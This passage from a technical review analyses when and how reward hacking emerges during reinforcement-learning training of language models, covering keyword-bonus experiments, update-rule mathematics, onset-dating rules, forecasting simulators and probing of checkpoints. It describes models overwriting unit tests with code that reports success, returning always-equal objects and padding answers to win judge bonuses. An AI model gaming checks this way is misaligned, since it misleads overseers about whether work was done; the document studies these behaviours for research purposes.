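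The variance peaks near liftoff mostly because of arithmetic. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Liftoff means crossing 50%, so the variance will peak around that point however the rate reaches it, which is too late to serve as an early warning.

The variance does help rule out the averaging effect described earlier, in which individual prompts switch abruptly at different times. If that had happened, responses to the same prompt would nearly always have agreed, and the variance within each group would have stayed near zero. Instead it climbed steeply, which means that the model was using the word in some responses to a prompt and not in others, so the rise in keyword use was fast but passed through intermediate policies.

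### Why one steady process produces a bend

A simple model shows how quickly such a hack should spread. Suppose a policy uses the word with probability p and otherwise leaves it out, and using it always earns Δ more reward. Training adjusts only the log-odds of using the word, and p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the log-odds do. How fast the log-odds change depends on the update rule.

The plain policy gradient changes the log-odds in proportion to the slope of expected reward with respect to the log-odds. Expected reward is pΔ plus a constant, so this slope is Δp(1 − p). Converting the change in log-odds back into a change in probability multiplies it by another p(1 − p). The hack rate therefore grows in proportion to p²(1 − p)², or roughly p² when the hack is rare. The first factor of p arises because training can reward the hack only when it occurs.

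Some methods divide the update by the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt. The best known is GRPO, which is widely used to train models to reason. The standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)), so the log-odds rise in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), and the probability of a rare hack grows at a rate proportional to p^1.5. Davis and Recht (2025) reach an equivalent result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They show that with pass-or-fail rewards, the plain gradient increases p itself, while GRPO approximately increases the arcsine of √p, which is steeper when p is small.

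Natural-gradient updates also correct for how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. In this model, they divide the plain update by p(1 − p), so the log-odds rise at a constant rate and a rare hack grows in proportion to p. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how common it is and how far its payoff exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this equation with the plain policy gradient and finds that the gradient's extra factor of p makes it slow to revive an action that has become rare.

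The wait until the hack rate reaches 50% is the sum of the time spent at each value of p. If p₀ is the starting rate, the wait scales roughly as log(1/p₀) when growth is proportional to p, as 1/√p₀ when it is proportional to p^1.5, and as 1/p₀ when it is proportional to p². The last column below is for a hypothetical run that starts at 0.1% and reaches 50% at step 1,000.

| Update rule | Growth of a rare hack | Increase in the wait if p₀ is 0.01% instead of 1% | Steps spent below 10% |
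|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | p | 2 times | 682 |
| Divided by reward spread | p^1.5 | 10 times | 916 |
| Plain policy gradient | p² | 93 times | 987 |

With the plain gradient, the hack rate stays below 10% for 987 steps and then rises from 10% to 50% in the next 13. The reward, the update rule and the two available behaviors stay the same throughout.

The bend is still there on a log-odds plot. In the same imaginary run, the first 893 steps raise the hack rate from 0.1% to 1%, adding 2.3 to the log-odds, and the last 13 steps add almost as much. Log-odds rise in a straight line only under natural-gradient updates. Under the other two rules, they rise faster and faster because a more common hack earns reward more often. So a sharp bend on a continuous scale, even log-odds, is not enough to establish a new mechanism.

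Anyone who knows the update rule can use a better check, which is to plot the hack's probability, p, on the scale that fits that rule. While the hack is rare, 1/p falls in a straight line under the plain gradient, and 1/√p falls in a straight line when updates are divided by the reward spread. If the plot bends while the hack is still rare, the run needs some further explanation.

### Which rule fits the words?

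To compare the three rules with the forest stories, we set each rule's speed so that it matches "forgotten" at 11 steps. We chose that word because it has the best-measured baseline of the five that started below 50%. We calculated the predictions below from the simple model; they are not Prime Intellect's.

| Word | Observed steps to 50% | Growth as p | Growth as p^1.5 | Growth as p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
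| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | More than 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

Growth as p^1.5 fits best overall. Growth in proportion to p fits "midnight" but predicts far too fast a rise for the three rarest words. It would also give all five words the same average rise in log-odds per step, but the averages are about 0.22 for "forgotten", 0.23 for "midnight", 0.12 for "ocean", 0.13 for "copper" and 0.06 for "Tuesday". Growth as p² predicts too slow a rise for every word, and could fit only if sampling error had distorted several of the baselines in the same direction.

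Prime Intellect's account of the experiments doesn't name the update rule. *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, a guide to the company's training software, gives the default as each response's reward minus its group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on one of the company's models, describes the same subtraction. If the keyword runs used the default, the simple model predicts growth proportional to p², which fits worst.

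Dividing by the reward spread might not have made growth proportional to p^1.5 anyway. That rule assumes groups large enough for their reward spread to reflect how rare the hack is. In a group of eight responses, a single hack gives a standard deviation of 0.33 whether the true rate is 1% or 0.01%. The division then magnifies every rare hack by the same amount, and growth is again proportional to p². Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*, a reference for its hosted training service, uses groups of eight in its sample configuration.

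The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the network, could explain the discrepancy. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each update by the root mean square of recent gradients, a measure of their typical size. If the gradient is zero except in the occasional batch that contains the rewarded word, its average is proportional to p, but its root mean square is proportional to √p. The log-odds then rise at a rate proportional to √p, so p grows at a rate proportional to p^1.5, even without any division by reward spread.

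Filtering could have a similar effect. Prime Intellect says the hosted service discards, by default, responses whose reward equals their group's average. If stories without the word all scored the same, groups with no hits would drop out and no longer dilute the few hits in the batch. The main delay would then be waiting for a batch that contains a hit. When the word appears in 0.16% of stories, only 18% of batches of 128 contain a hit, compared with 87% when it appears in 1.56%. This fits the slow start for the rarest words, a period Prime Intellect calls a search phase.

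Besides frequency, the words differ in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" can describe a key or the color of leaves, while "Tuesday" needs a different sort of story. Data from five words with such uncertain baselines aren't enough to identify the update rule, but none of the candidate explanations requires a new mechanism to appear partway through training.

Real updates also depart from the smooth, exact ones in these formulas. Hacking still grew when Moya and colleagues trained with GRPO and a version of Adam, which violate their theory's assumptions. The hacked share rose in all five seeds, from 56% to 98% on average. But hacking was already common when those runs began, so they don't test the long flat stretch.

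### When the honest task stops competing

The wait also depended on how the researchers scored the visible task. They changed how the checks counted toward the visible reward but kept the prompts and the hidden reward for "silver" the same.

| How the visible task was scored | Visible reward during training | Steps until 50% used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every check passed | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
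| Only the easiest check counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if any check passed | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model couldn't improve its visible reward, either because the task was too hard or because it was already getting full marks. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible and hidden rewards compete for the little information each training step carries, so when the model isn't learning from the visible reward, it learns from the hidden one instead. In a related experiment, the researchers added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The rule made the visible reward harder to raise, and the model hacked more, even though the rule should have discouraged the hack.

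The competition can't be quite that simple under the company's default rule. The combined reward is a weighted sum, so subtracting the group average leaves the sum of a visible part and a hidden part. A strong push toward following the rules therefore doesn't weaken the push toward "silver" unless something links the two. Including "silver" might make other rules harder to follow, which would lower Δ. Or an optimizer like Adam might shrink every update when the visible reward adds a lot of variation to the gradient.

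The order of the last two rows also fits the competition account poorly. Visible reward improved by 0.28 when all the checks counted and by 0.18 when seven did, yet the hack took over sooner in the first case. Chance may partly explain this, since Prime Intellect reports one figure per setting and no error bars. In separate prompt experiments, the hack took off at step 64 in a run with no added instructions. If that run used the same task as the one that reached 50% at step 58, chance alone can shift the timing by six steps. That is more than the difference between the two settings where visible reward began at 1.0.

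Oddly, in those prompt experiments, telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colors brought takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because the instruction made the model more likely to mention silver. Telling it that it could optimize for any scoring pattern moved takeoff to step 51. In a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, the ban on metals again sped up the hack, from step 66 to step 53, but the permissive prompt produced no takeoff within 100 steps. Prime Intellect takes the larger model's slower hacking as support for its account, but with no added instructions the two models differed by only two steps.

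If difficulty does matter, a sudden rise could have another cause. The hack may spread slowly while the model is still learning the visible task, then speed up when that learning stalls. Unlike in the two-behavior model, the conditions change partway through the run. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by fitting the hack's growth before the visible reward levels off and checking whether it speeds up afterward by more than the fit predicts.

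### A different policy made from old behavior

Over these runs, the policy went from using "Tuesday" in about one story in 640 to using it in nearly half, and its stories changed in other ways too. Nine other words that the researchers tracked shifted by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The researchers think the model moved from atmospheric fairy tales to more specific adventure stories in which a day of the week could plausibly appear. Rewarding "copper", which was almost as rare at first, changed the other words very little.

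An experiment with two invented characters shows how much a model's behavior can change when training only selects among things it already does. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a 1-billion-parameter model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused questions labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. Only the labels differed between the two sets of questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers.

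The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five seeds, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Someone who tested only B questions would have seen a working model turn into one that always refused. But the model already refused these questions when it answered as Alice before reinforcement learning began, and training only made it answer as Alice more often.

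Barzdukas and colleagues also found a measurement artifact. They had measured accuracy by always taking the model's most likely next token, which magnified small imbalances between the two characters. If a model's preference for Alice moves from 49% to 51%, this test can show a complete switch from Bob to Alice. In preliminary runs that sampled answers at random instead, accuracy on A questions started at 30% and doubled to 60%, as the rise in Alice's share would suggest. Researchers who always take the most likely token when testing for reward hacking could record a gradual change as a jump on every prompt where the hack's probability crosses 50%.

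The keyword experiments cover only one kind of hack, which is either present or absent, in models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Prime Intellect lists hacks that vary by degree as future work. For a hack such as padding answers, there may be no single probability p to follow, because the model can lengthen its answers a little at a time and each small increase may earn more reward.

Hacks in realistic tasks may also be harder to reinforce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less hacking than the researchers had expected, and they suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained don't carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. A model may have to find an exploit again on the next problem, whereas "silver" earns its bonus in any response, so every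 rewarded use can make the next one more likely.

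## Coding loopholes and biased judges: when hacking is said to start

When the hack is a planted keyword, researchers can easily tell when hacking starts by counting the responses that contain it. In more realistic training, a model may try a hack and fail, or add one to an otherwise good answer, so researchers need a rule for deciding when hacking has begun. Two reasonable rules can place the start more than 200 steps apart in the same run, and the choice of rule also affects how sudden the onset looks.

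### Twelve dates for each run

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest evidence on when hacking starts, and gives each onset as a range. Its training environment, CHERRL, trains Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write answers that score highly with a larger language model acting as judge. The judge follows a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer has a feature the researchers chose in advance. The sum is the proxy reward, and the clean score stands in for the true reward.

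The researchers rewarded four features, one per run: particular words, polite closing phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part layout. They tried each on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Six of the eight combinations produced hacking. Polite closings on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench did not, probably because the model rarely produced those features in the first place.

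To date the onset of hacking, the researchers tracked the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score at every step, along with the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. They averaged each over five steps, then found the first step at which both had passed their cutoffs. They used three cutoffs for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gave 12 estimates of the onset per run. They chose the most common estimate and broke ties in favor of the earlier step.

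| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Official onset | Range of the 12 dates | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| HealthBench | Polite closings | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |

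The study treats a narrow range as a sign of a sharp transition, which is reasonable, but the range covers only the early part of the rise. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earned it, and a gap of 0.12 means that 24% did. The rest of the rise could be fast or slow. In the HealthBench run with the 4-step range, the share of answers using the rewarded words rose from 20% at step 93 to 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111, adding about 0.10 to the log-odds per step. In the layout run, the share took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, adding about 0.004 per step.

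In five of the six runs, the official onset is the earliest of the 12 dates the rules give, and in the sixth it is one step later. This is probably because the researchers defined a high-scoring answer as one with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, while one without it needs 0.99. Suppose 10% of answers have the feature, and that with or without it, 10% of answers have clean scores of at least 0.99 and another 50% fall between 0.49 and 0.99. Then 60% of the answers with the feature qualify, compared with 10% of the others, so the feature appears in 40% of high-scoring answers. The share of high-scoring answers with the feature passes all four of its cutoffs early, so the gap alone decides the date. The 12 rules then give only three dates, four times each, and the tie-break picks the earliest.

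The estimated onset in the layout run varies widely with the method used. The official onset is step 301, but the strictest rule puts it at step 443. A separate analysis in the study's appendix, which smooths the data differently, has the layout's share reaching 20% at step 171. The share may have risen slowly because the model had more trouble producing the layout. When the researchers asked the model to produce each feature, it succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for the other three but only 66% for the layout. The wide range in this case seems to reflect a behavior that really did spread slowly.

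The rule can also move the onset when the behavior stays nearly the same. The researchers repeated the layout run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The layout's share reached 20% at step 171 with bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5 and at step 169 with a bonus of 1.0, and it reached 30% at step 311 or 312 in all three runs. Yet the official onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262 as the bonus grew. If the researchers kept the same cutoffs, the larger bonus would itself produce this shift, because a gap of 0.08 requires 27% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0.

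None of the 12 rules checks whether the clean score has stopped rising, although the study's definition of reward hacking requires this. The dates therefore mark when the model began to exploit the bonus, and the harm to its answers may have started earlier or later.

The study also introduced an AI agent that dates the onset from training logs, without access to the clean scores. Over the six runs, the best version missed the official dates by a total of 120 steps. The layout run accounts for 82 of those, even though the agent's estimate for it, step 383, is well inside the range. If only the distance outside each range counts as error, the total falls to 11 steps, so most of the apparent error came from disagreement about what counts as the start.

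### Forecasting the date before training

*SimHack* dates the onset of hacking to the first training step with a hack rate of at least 50%. It draws on 325 runs that trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. The runs cover 33 combinations of settings and two loopholes. One loophole lets the model supply code that grades its own answer, and the other accepts any program that handles the examples shown in the problem.

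The researchers wanted to forecast when hacking would start in a run before launching it, so they built a simulator that tracks behavior without modeling the network's internal workings. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. At each simulated step, it samples outcomes for the problems scheduled for that step and compares each outcome's reward with the others for the same problem, much as GRPO does. It then adjusts the log-odds for every problem, including those not scheduled for that step, because a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers estimate the size of these effects from a few real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times with different random draws gives a spread of predicted onset times.

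For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to forecast the median onset for the larger model under eight combinations of settings. They also ran the larger model ten times under each combination. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average. By comparison, when they repeatedly split each set of ten real runs in half and used the median of one half to predict the median of the other, the predictions were off by 23.5%.

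The second figure measures chance variation, because the two halves had the same starting model and settings. A forecast midway between the two medians would have half that error, about 11.8%, so the simulator did about as well as anyone could expect on this test. One of the eight settings had zero error for both methods, probably because most of its runs never reached 50% and the researchers assigned such runs the final step. Without that setting, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

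Luck mattered much more in some settings than in others. When the researchers ordered the problems from the least to the most hack-prone, the medians of the two halves differed by 45% on average. When they put the easiest problems first, the difference was 9%. These runs all began with the same hack rate, which is one reason the initial rate doesn't determine when hacking starts.

A higher starting rate can still make hacking start earlier when little else changes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models on an arithmetic puzzle that also let them tamper with the problem or the code that checks the answer. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking rose most slowly after the 5% mixture. SimHack compares models and settings that differ in more ways,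 so other influences can outweigh the starting rate.

The CHERRL paper proposes a different early sign. It compares how often the rewarded feature appeared in good and poor answers over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Self-praise was much less common in good answers, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and it took off last on both sets of tasks. The other features had ratios between 0.86 and 1.09 and took off earlier. But the link between the ratio and the timing is weaker than the study suggests. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the rewarded layout had a higher ratio on VerInstruct than the rewarded words had on HealthBench, but took off almost 200 steps later.

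SimHack's results weaken the claim that hacking comes without warning, whether or not the rise is steep. Suppose a forecast puts the onset at step 200 and is usually off by about 11%, or 22 steps. A team that stops training at step 150 will probably avoid the takeover, even if the hack rate would have gone from 10% to 90% in five steps. A steep rise is, if anything, easier to forecast, because its onset date hardly depends on the rule used to define onset. The layout run would be harder to forecast, since a forecaster would first have to choose among onset dates 142 steps apart.

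The researchers also used the forecasts to choose the order of the training problems. They designed new orderings and trained on the four that did best in simulation. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. The simulator therefore captures enough of what drives the timing to help people change it.

To give this kind of warning, though, the researchers had to know both loopholes in advance, recognize the hacks automatically, and have earlier runs on the same problems. To estimate the starting probabilities for the grading loophole, they sampled 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about a million in all. None of this would help with an exploit that nobody had thought to look for. The simulator was also at best slightly better than five real runs at predicting early takeovers, measured by the step at which 20% of runs have crossed the threshold.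 A cautious team would care more about that step than about the median.

### Sudden runs, gradual average

Because onset varies so much between identical runs, averaging them can hide a sudden change. Suppose ten runs each jump from a hack rate of 2% to 98% in a single step, the first at step 110, the second at step 130, and so on up to step 290. The average then rises almost linearly, by about 10 percentage points every 20 steps. At step 200 it is exactly 50%, although five runs are at 2% and the other five are at 98%. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that hacking increases gradually within each run, over 180 steps.

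Averaging over runs has the same effect as averaging over prompts, but here plotting each run separately avoids the problem. Aligning the runs at their own onsets before averaging would also work, and would restore the one-step jump in the example.

However, lining runs up at their onset can create a false jump if noise can trigger the onset rule. Most SimHack runs sampled 256 attempts per step. If the true hack rate stays at 45% and the attempts are independent, the sampled rate has about a 6% chance of reaching 50% at any given step, and about a 47% chance of doing so at least once in ten steps. The rule counts the first such reading as the onset. Averaging many runs lined up at these chance readings would show a bump of several percentage points at the onset, even though the true rate never changed.

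Smoothing the curve first makes these false alarms less likely but blurs real jumps. CHERRL's five-step average would turn a one-step jump from 2% to 98% into readings of 2%, 21%, 40%, 60%, 79% and 98%. The 12 onset dates for such a jump would still differ by only one step, because the smoothed curve rises from below the lowest cutoff to above the highest in two readings. The narrowest range of onset dates in the study is 4 steps, so even its sharpest transition was probably somewhat more gradual than a one-step jump.

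### A hack that fails, fades and returns

In each run described so far, a single hack becomes more common. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) describe runs in which one form of hacking replaces another. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard programming problems, and let them overwrite the code that tests their answers. The instructions did not suggest doing this. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, whether these were the originals or the model's replacements.

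Wu and Tang divide the runs into three phases. For about the first 10 steps, the models often replaced the tests with new ones that still checked the answer, and their own programs usually failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, they did this less and mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, but now with code that reported success without checking anything. This method worked and soon dominated. The same sequence appeared with five random seeds for each model. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when it had the chance, and Llama hacked 78.9%.

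When hacking began here depends on what counts as a hack. SimHack's labels for its similar loophole include failed attempts and would probably cover most of the early replacements, so by that definition hacking was common from the first step. If only successful hacks count, it began around step 25. A curve of all attempts would fall and then rise, while a curve of successful ones would stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply.

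These runs are good evidence that the models' strategy changed, because the replacement code in the later hacks does something different from the code in the earlier ones, and no choice of scale or cutoff could create that difference. They are weaker evidence that the working strategy was new. Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems honestly taught the models what a passing answer looks like. A simpler possibility is that the working hack was present but rare from the start, and training favored it all along.

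Suppose that at first 60% of attempts are failed hacks, 39.9% are honest and 0.1% are working hacks. Failed hacks earn 0.5 points and working ones earn 3.5. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and always compile, they earn 1.1 on average. Suppose also that, for any two behaviors, each training step raises the logarithm of the ratio of their shares by 0.1 per point of difference in their rewards.

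| Step | Failed hacks | Honest attempts | Working hacks | All hacking attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 54% | 1.5% | 46% |
| 20 | 26% | 57% | 17% | 43% |
| 30 | 5% | 22% | 73% | 78% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 3% | 97% | 97% |

Hacking declines and then returns in a form that works, even though the rewards and the update rule stay the same and the working hack becomes more common from the first step. Working hacks reach half of all attempts at step 27. With these numbers, the three phases can arise from the growth of a rare behavior, without the model discovering a new strategy in the middle of training. Wu and Tang's runs made 256 attempts per step, so if the starting rate was about 1 in 1,000, the logs of the first ten steps would probably contain several working hacks. If there were none in those logs or in a much larger sample from the original models,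 that would favor the idea that the strategy was new.

Wu and Tang's follow-up experiments show that the timing depends on how much reward the model can get from honest solutions. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, though Llama did. The researchers also limited how many correct answers could count toward each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. With lower limits, the retreat from hacking was shorter and the return to it came earlier. Both explanations predict this, since a working hack has a larger advantage when honest solutions bring less reward. The result also agrees with Prime Intellect's finding that "silver" spread fastest when the model couldn't improve on its visible task.

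They also tracked a continuous measure inside the models. They compared the models' internal activity on pairs of sentences, one about exploiting a shortcut and the other about doing the job properly, to find a direction that corresponds to taking shortcuts. They scored each attempt along this direction. In one check, a hack scored higher than a non-hacking attempt in 97% of random pairings. The average score rose during training along with the hack rate. But a score that separates hacks this well will rise on average whenever hacks become more common, so the average adds little to what the hack rate already shows about how abrupt the change was. The scores of the non-hacking attempts alone, in the steps before hacking returned, would be more informative.

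### Dates from a handful of evaluations

Every study above measured behavior at each training step or close to it. Evaluating a model on separate test questions takes longer, so researchers do it less often, which makes the start of hacking harder to date. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward gave credit for correct answers and for good habits, such as basing answers on the retrieved text, and subtracted penalties for wasteful or malformed searches. The model could earn the credit for good habits even when its answers were wrong.

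Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302. But by the same chapter's figures, the model's accuracy on held-out questions had already fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1000, when the reward was still high, so the hacking had evidently started at least 300 steps before Verma's date. Step 1302 is when the run visibly collapsed, with answers growing so long that the length limit cut them off.

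It is hard to say how much earlier, because Verma's timeline has only four entries between steps 500 and 1416. Accuracy could have fallen steadily by 1.4 points per 100 steps from step 500 to step 1000, or it could have kept rising until step 900 and then dropped within ten steps. The readings at steps 500 and 1000 fit both paths, but only the second would be a sharp transition.

The readings may also be noisy. Verma warns that the project's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. If the two averages came from 36 questions in each of six datasets, the standard error of their difference would be about 4 points, and a fall of 6.9 points could plausibly be chance. With 500 questions per dataset, the size Verma later adopted, the standard error would be about 1 point, and the fall would be too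 large to attribute to chance.

The training reward also lags behind the model's real ability. Verma estimates the lag at 50 to 100 steps in these experiments and advises other researchers to measure it for themselves. That is small compared with the gaps in the search agent's timeline, but longer than most of the ranges in CHERRL.

In an exploratory test in the CHERRL study, an AI agent looked for the onset of hacking in the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words. The agent compared mainly the first and last checkpoints. It correctly recognized the hack but dated its onset to step 631, the final checkpoint, instead of step 116.

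### Comparing the rules

| Study | What counts as the onset | How the researchers sampled the run | Reported onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL | Reward gap and share of high-scoring answers both pass a cutoff, with 12 pairs of cutoffs | Five-step average | Steps 68 to 478, with ranges of 4 to 142 steps |
| *SimHack* | At least 50% of attempts are hacks, including some failed ones | Every step | A spread of dates for each combination of settings |
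| Prime Intellect | 50% of responses contain the rewarded word | Every step | From 0 to more than 100 steps |
| Wu and Tang | No fixed cutoff; phases based on the curves | Every step | Working hacks take off after about step 25 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | No fixed cutoff | Rolling average | Within 100 steps for most models that hacked after fine-tuning |
| Verma | Reward and accuracy visibly part | Four entries between steps 500 and 1416 | Step 1302, though accuracy had fallen by step 1000 |
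| Pan and colleagues | True reward appears to drop suddenly | Separate networks of different sizes | A network size, not a training step |

Even two studies that both chose a 50% cutoff could measure different things. One reason is that the hack rate can depend on how the model picks its tokens during testing. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' trained models, the hack rate was 96.3% when the model always chose the most likely next token and 85.0% when it sampled at random. In another, it was about 60% either way. A 90% cutoff would count the first model as fully taken over by hacking when it chose the most likely token, but not when it sampled.

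The slower a hack spreads, the more its onset date depends on the cutoff. Besides 50%, researchers have used cutoffs of 25% and 2% to date changes in language models' behavior. If the log-odds of hacking rose at a constant rate, matching the speed of the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the hack rate would pass 2% about 39 steps before it passed 50%, and 25% about 11 steps before. At the speed of the layout run, those gaps would be about 1,000 and 285 steps. A single onset date is therefore meaningful only for a fast rise, and a study that gives one should also state how long the hack rate took to rise from one level to another, such as from 10% to 90%, in each run.

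## Measurements taken before hacking becomes visible

An onset date marks when hacking passes some level, but the model may have been changing long before that. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for earlier changes by questioning Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter model, throughout its training on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set, and the true reward was the share it passed in the complete set. The software that ran the incomplete tests had three known loopholes. One let a program return an object that counts as equal to any value, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded.

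Beigi and colleagues date the start of sustained hacking to about step 164. True reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100, more than 60 steps earlier, and eventually fell to 0.12.

### Programs between honest work and hacks

Part of that gap comes from the definition of a hack, which uses two cutoffs. A program is a hack if it passes at least 80% of the incomplete tests but less than 10% of the complete ones. Programs that meet the first cutoff are "narrow-honest" if they pass between 10% and 80% of the complete tests, and "robust-honest" if they pass at least 80%. Sustained hacking begins when at least 25% of programs are hacks in two evaluations in a row.

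Cutoffs like these can hide a long decline. Suppose every program passes the incomplete tests, but the share of complete tests each one passes falls steadily from 50% to 5% over 90 steps. The hack rate is zero until step 80 and then jumps to 100%, although 40 of the 45 points were lost before the jump.

A milder change occurred in the real run, where robust-honest programs were common early on and then declined, while narrow-honest ones became more common before hacks took over. Many of the narrow-honest programs were presumably real attempts that handled the cases the incomplete tests covered but missed others. They count as reward hacking in the broad sense, since they raise the proxy without a matching rise in true reward. The harm therefore began earlier and grew more gradually than the hack rate suggests.

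A narrow-honest program is a flawed attempt at the task, not a halfway version of a hack. For example, a sorting program that fails on repeated numbers still tries to sort, whereas a program that returns an object that compares equal to everything doesn't sort at all. To see whether the policy moved smoothly from one to the other, researchers could plot the full distribution of true scores among programs that pass the incomplete tests. A single peak moving toward zero would suggest a continuous decline, while a separate cluster growing at zero would suggest that a different kind of program was replacing honest attempts.

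EleutherAI had trouble with the same distinction in its earlier reinforcement-learning runs. It measured hacking by the gap between a flawed grader and a secure one, but many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

### Questioning the model at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of problems and programs. For each program, they asked whether it solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and what concrete mechanism, if any, would let it pass the tests while failing the task. The model didn't see test results or scores. Two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers got at least 4. Because the programs never changed, a rising score reflects a change in the model and not in the programs it was writing.

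The probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate reached 25%. The answers also improved in sequence, with assessments of correctness passing a cutoff of 0.25 near step 27, predictions about the tests near step 47, and explanations of the exploit near step 103.

The 40-step lead depends on the two cutoffs. The hack rate was 25% at step 164 and about 40% at step 180, a rise in log-odds of about 0.04 per step. If the log-odds had been rising at that rate since step 124, the hack rate would already have been about 6% then, and a few hundred ordinary samples would have revealed it without any special questions.

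A better test is whether the probe score predicts anything the current hack rate doesn't. Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before the onset, sorted them by both measures, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low probe score | Middle probe score | High probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group (below 5%) | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle group | 12% | 31% | 56% |
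| Highest group (15% to 30%) | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The probe score seems to help predict how fast hacking will grow, because checkpoints below 5% with high probe scores later hacked more than checkpoints at 15% to 30% with low ones. If all runs followed the same rising curve, a checkpoint that was behind could not overtake one that was ahead. The comparison would be stronger with log-odds in place of three broad groups. The lowest group includes hack rates of both 0.1% and 4.9%, whose log-odds differ by almost 4, so within that group a high probe score might only identify checkpoints that were closer to 5%.

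### What the probe score measures

The probe score is itself a thresholded metric, and it requires three good answers at once. If each answer were good independently of the others, raising the chance of a good answer from 53% to 92% would raise the score from 0.15 to about 0.77. Beigi and colleagues give roughly the lower score for an honest model, and the score leveled off at roughly the higher one. A steep rise in the score is therefore compatible with more gradual improvement in each answer.

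The sequence could also arise because some questions are harder than others. Saying whether a program works is easier than explaining a loophole in detail, so a single improving skill could pass the three cutoffs at different times. The correlations between the answers are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Scores for assessing correctness and explaining exploits had a correlation of only 0.28, which fell to 0.12 after the researchers adjusted for checkpoint, type of exploit and other differences.

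The grading rules also give credit for a clear assessment of whether a program is correct, but don't specify that the assessment has to be right, so the threshold at step 27 doesn't show that the model could recognize a hack. In its reasoning at step 40, the model treated known hacks as correct solutions 82% of the time. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and the share of cases in which the model acknowledged that the program was wrong had risen from 11% to 74%.

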